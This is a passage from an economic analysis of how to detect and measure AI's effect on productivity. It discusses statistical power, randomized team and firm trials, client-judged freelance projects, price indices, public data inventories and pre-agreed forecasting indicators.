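| 1948–2000 | 1.62 | 42 years | about 5 years |

Even these waits are optimistic, because the formula holds only if the whole rise arrives at once, one year's variation doesn't affect the next, and statisticians never revise their figures. After 34 years, a true rise of 0.5 points would have only a 50 percent chance of passing the test, because random variation could hide part of it. An 80 percent chance would take about 68 years.

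The formula also treats the old growth rate as known exactly. If economists estimate it from the 12 years between 2007 and 2019, twice its standard error is 2 × 1.45 / √12, or 0.84 points. They could then never detect a rise of 0.5 points, and they would need about five and a half years to detect a rise of 1.5 points.

National productivity data can therefore test forecasts of large gains but not small ones. If AI added 5 points a year, as some enthusiasts expect, the gain would be detectable in the first full year. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year would take about 1,700 years to detect. Researchers would still have to work out whether AI caused any rise they detected.

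Economists can detect a change in productivity growth sooner by also looking at pay and consumption. In standard growth theory, output per hour, hourly pay and consumption relative to hours worked share a long-run trend, because pay follows what workers produce and households spend more as they get richer. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, used all three to look for the computer boom of the 1990s. Productivity figures alone did not establish that growth had sped up. With pay and consumption added, their model would have detected the change within two years of when later data placed it, although they also write that the probability of faster growth became fairly high only with data through the end of 1999.

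This method may work less well for AI. It assumes that labor's share of income stays roughly constant, but if the gains go mainly to the owners of chips and software, pay won't keep up with productivity. It also can't find gains that the statistics miss. Kahn and Rich point out that an inaccurate price index could distort several of the series at once.

Comparing industries can help identify the cause of the recent pickup in productivity. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, a July 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, tests AI against the rival explanation that firms kept surplus workers during the pandemic and later let the surplus shrink. The number of surplus workers an industry had kept predicted where growth in hours slowed most after 2022, while none of six measures of exposure to AI did, including one based on about two million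 Claude conversations.

If the rival explanation is right and firms were only working off a surplus, productivity growth should fall back once hiring returns to normal. If growth stays high while hours rise again, the surplus can't be the main cause. Industry figures for the years since 2024 will be a better test of AI's effect than earlier figures, because far more firms use AI now.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the sectors most exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones. This comparison removes the effect of anything that hits all sectors alike, such as a recession. However, productivity in finance and information may have been following a different trend from productivity in construction before AI arrived, and with so few sectors, a widening gap could easily be due to chance.

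### Faster evidence from teams, clients and prices

Studies of teams and firms can give answers within a year or two if they avoid the distortions that spoiled METR's second trial, in which the developers who valued AI most stayed away or withheld tasks. METR lists several alternatives, including shorter, better-paid experiments, which would make participants more willing to work without AI. Another is to assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop people from withholding particular tasks. But the keenest users would be even less willing to take part, and the study would be less able to detect an effect.

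Random rollout avoids some of these problems. A company that has already decided to buy agents for all its teams can randomly choose which teams get them first, then compare everything the two groups finish. Teams don't have to volunteer and can't withhold tasks. The company should still count teams that ignore their agents as having AI, or it will again measure only the enthusiasts.

Such a trial has to be large. Suppose output differs between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percent. With 20 teams in each group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 20 × √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 6.3 percentage points, so only a gain of about 13 percent or more could be distinguished from chance. With 200 teams in each group, that threshold falls to about 4 percent. If half the teams with agents never use them, the average gain halves, and the company needs four times as many teams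 to detect it.

Comparing teams within a firm can still give a misleading answer about bottlenecks. If the teams with agents send twice as much code to the firm's only security reviewers, the other teams have to wait longer too. The teams with agents then look more productive by comparison, even if the firm releases no more software than before. To measure the effect on a whole firm's output, researchers would have to choose at random which firms get AI, for example when a government program offers AI subscriptions and training to small businesses and has more applicants than places.

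The best check on whether tests overstate usefulness would be to let paying clients judge whole projects. A freelance platform could ask clients for permission to assign their jobs at random to an AI agent, a freelancer or a freelancer with an agent. It would tell them which one did the work only after they had accepted or rejected it. Including every kind of job would remove the bias toward tasks whose results are easy to check. Clients also have money at stake, so they have more reason than a hired grader to look closely. Some defects appear only in use, so the platform should also count refunds and repairs over the following months. Some selection bias would remain, because the clients who agree may be unusually tolerant of AI.

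Most measurements of time saved leave out the time that other people lose. Suppose an analyst writes and checks a report in two hours with AI, instead of six hours by hand. Three colleagues then each spend half an hour trying to understand a vague passage, and a manager spends an hour and a half correcting figures. The analyst has saved four hours, but the firm has saved only one. A full measurement has to include the time everyone spends checking and correcting the report, not just the author's time. For people who run several agents at once, comparing a week's finished work with the hours worked that week makes more sense than timing each task.

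Comparing firms by how heavily they use AI would help separate shallow use from bottlenecks, which asking only whether they use it can't do. Output should keep rising with heavier use if shallow use is the main problem, but the gains should level off early if bottlenecks are. Well-run firms may both use more AI and grow faster, so researchers should at least compare each firm with its own past. They would learn more if an AI company gave randomly chosen customers a larger usage allowance for a year, because the extra use wouldn't depend on how well run a firm was.

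Prices can reveal gains that firms pass on to customers. Researchers could ask the same 50 translation agencies every quarter for a quote on the same 100-page manual, buy some of the translations, and have experts grade them without knowing when they were made. If the price fell by half and the quality held up, customers would have gained, even if the agencies' revenue hadn't grown. Quotes for a service that AI barely affects would show how prices were moving in general. A stable price would be weaker evidence that there were no gains, because agencies with little competition can keep the savings as profit.

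### Present systems and their successors

These studies measure the systems people use during the study period. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold in the 18 months that a trial and its analysis might take. The result would still show what the tested systems were worth, but it couldn't refute a forecast about later ones.

Evidence about the trend has the opposite weakness, because it depends on extrapolation. Merali forecasts a 20 percent gain in US productivity over ten years by extrapolating the improvement from one model to the next until the average productivity gain on affected tasks reaches 175 percent. Merali multiplies that figure by the tasks' share of the economy and by labor's share of costs, but the version of Hulten's theorem that Acemoglu used has the cost saving in place of the productivity gain. Someone who produces 175 percent more per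 hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work, and using that number lowers the forecast to about 7 percent.

Repeating the same study with each new generation of models would measure both current performance and how it changes over time. If clients on the freelance platform accepted 20 percent of agents' projects one year and 40 percent the next, under the same rules, the increase would be better evidence about future work than any benchmark score.

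### Better data

Soto and colleagues published a three-part inventory of public data in July 2026. The first part tracks what AI can do and what it costs, using time horizons and chip costs. The second tracks investment and adoption, using data center construction, company spending and Census surveys. The third tracks the effects, using sector productivity, youth unemployment, layoffs and job openings. Anyone can update most of these series without an AI company's permission.

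The inventory covers test scores and national statistics well, but the steps between them poorly. It has no series on how much AI work clients accept, how long people spend checking that work, how many hours they use AI, or the price of AI services. Posted prices may differ from what large customers pay, and a better model can cost more per word but need fewer words for the same task. The inventory can therefore show that capability is rising faster than productivity, but not at which step the gains are lost.

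Some of Goldschlag's eleven proposals would fill that gap. Only about 10 to 15 percent of the businesses sampled respond to each round of the Census Bureau's biweekly survey, which leaves 20,000 to 30,000 responses. A longer annual survey is more detailed, but its results arrive about two years late and it doesn't include questions about AI every year. Goldschlag recommends including them every year and linking the answers to the records employers file for unemployment insurance. If those records also listed occupations, as Washington State already requires, researchers could see whether firms that use AI hire fewer junior programmers than firms that don't.

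Linked records would be a large improvement on exposure scores, which are only guesses about who uses AI. They also don't depend on anyone's memory. People at a firm that adopted AI last year may remember what changed, but after five years of new software, managers and products, nobody there can say what AI contributed. Linked records still can't show whether AI caused the difference between two firms.

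AI companies have the most detailed data on use, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have all published analyses of it. But each company sees only its own customers, often doesn't know which industry they work in, and can stop publishing at any time. A conversation log ends when the user leaves, so it can't show whether an answer saved time or caused an expensive mistake. Goldschlag proposes common methods for classifying use, and agreements that would let statistical agencies confidentially match AI companies' business customers to official records. This may be the most valuable of the proposals, because it would let researchers compare many thousands of firms by how heavily they use AI. But it would also require AI companies to hand over data that might show their products are less useful than they claim.

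Coyle (2025) argues in *Measuring AI's economic impact* that governments need to collect data systematically because even basic facts are missing, such as which firms use AI agents and what for. Coyle's suggested indicators include energy consumption, data use, shifts in the labor market, the adoption of agents, and how people spend their time at home and at work. Energy and data use are weak evidence about the gap, since a data center uses as much electricity to write an unused report as a useful one. Time-use surveys would be more informative because they could record the time people save by using free chatbots, which GDP leaves out.

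Better data would cost little compared with a wrong forecast. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office began including productivity gains from AI in its budget forecasts for Congress. CSIS reports that, by the office's figures, productivity growth 0.1 percentage points lower than expected adds about $300 billion to federal deficits over ten years. A bipartisan Senate bill, the AI DATA Act, would expand federal data collection on AI and require a yearly report on its effects on workers. Outside government, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) began a regular series in June.

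### Indicators agreed in advance

People who disagree about AI could also write down beforehand what would change their minds. *What indicators should we watch to disambiguate AGI* (Newman, January 2025) tried this by describing a slow and a fast path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and listing signs that would help tell them apart. It defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 percent of economic activity. On the fast path, many of the signs should have shown major progress in 2025, and nearly all of them in 2026.

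The evidence at the end of 2026 is mixed. Spending on data centers has kept growing, and agents complete checkable tasks that take people more than a day, whereas in the slow scenario they struggle with anything over a few hours. That scenario runs to 2035 and has AI only doubling the speed of AI researchers, which has probably already happened at Anthropic. But the fast scenario also required AI to master tasks without clear right answers and to spread well beyond early adopters. Models are still weaker at open-ended work, and most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

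Some of the signs are hard to score. Newman gave no number for "widespread adoption of AI agents", for example, so nobody can say whether 10 million accounts for Meta's agent meet it. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about AGI. AGI has no standard test, so two people who forecast different dates for it may mean different things.

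Precise indicators can also fail if the measurement changes. METR's new tasks made it impossible to score Cotra's forecasts fairly, and the Census Bureau now asks businesses about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. A good agreement would specify the exact version of the test, the date, a judge, and what happens if the test is discontinued.

If agents took over most of the work in a large profession next year, sceptics would have to concede at once, but if nothing like that happened, enthusiasts could keep moving their predicted date back by a year. Each side therefore has to commit to a deadline as well as an event.

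Agreement about AI's capabilities might not settle the main dispute, because two experts could predict the same future benchmark scores and still expect very different economic growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's post of the same title, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 leading economists and 52 AI industry and policy experts.

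Conditional forecasts address that disagreement directly. For example, forecasters could predict how fast US labor productivity will grow over the three years after clients first accept 60 percent of a new set of freelance projects done by AI. A three-year average has a standard error of about 0.84 percentage points, so the result could distinguish a forecast of 2 percent a year from one of 5 percent, but not from one of 2.5 percent. Forecasters whose predictions are that close would learn more by predicting the price of translating a 100-page manual.
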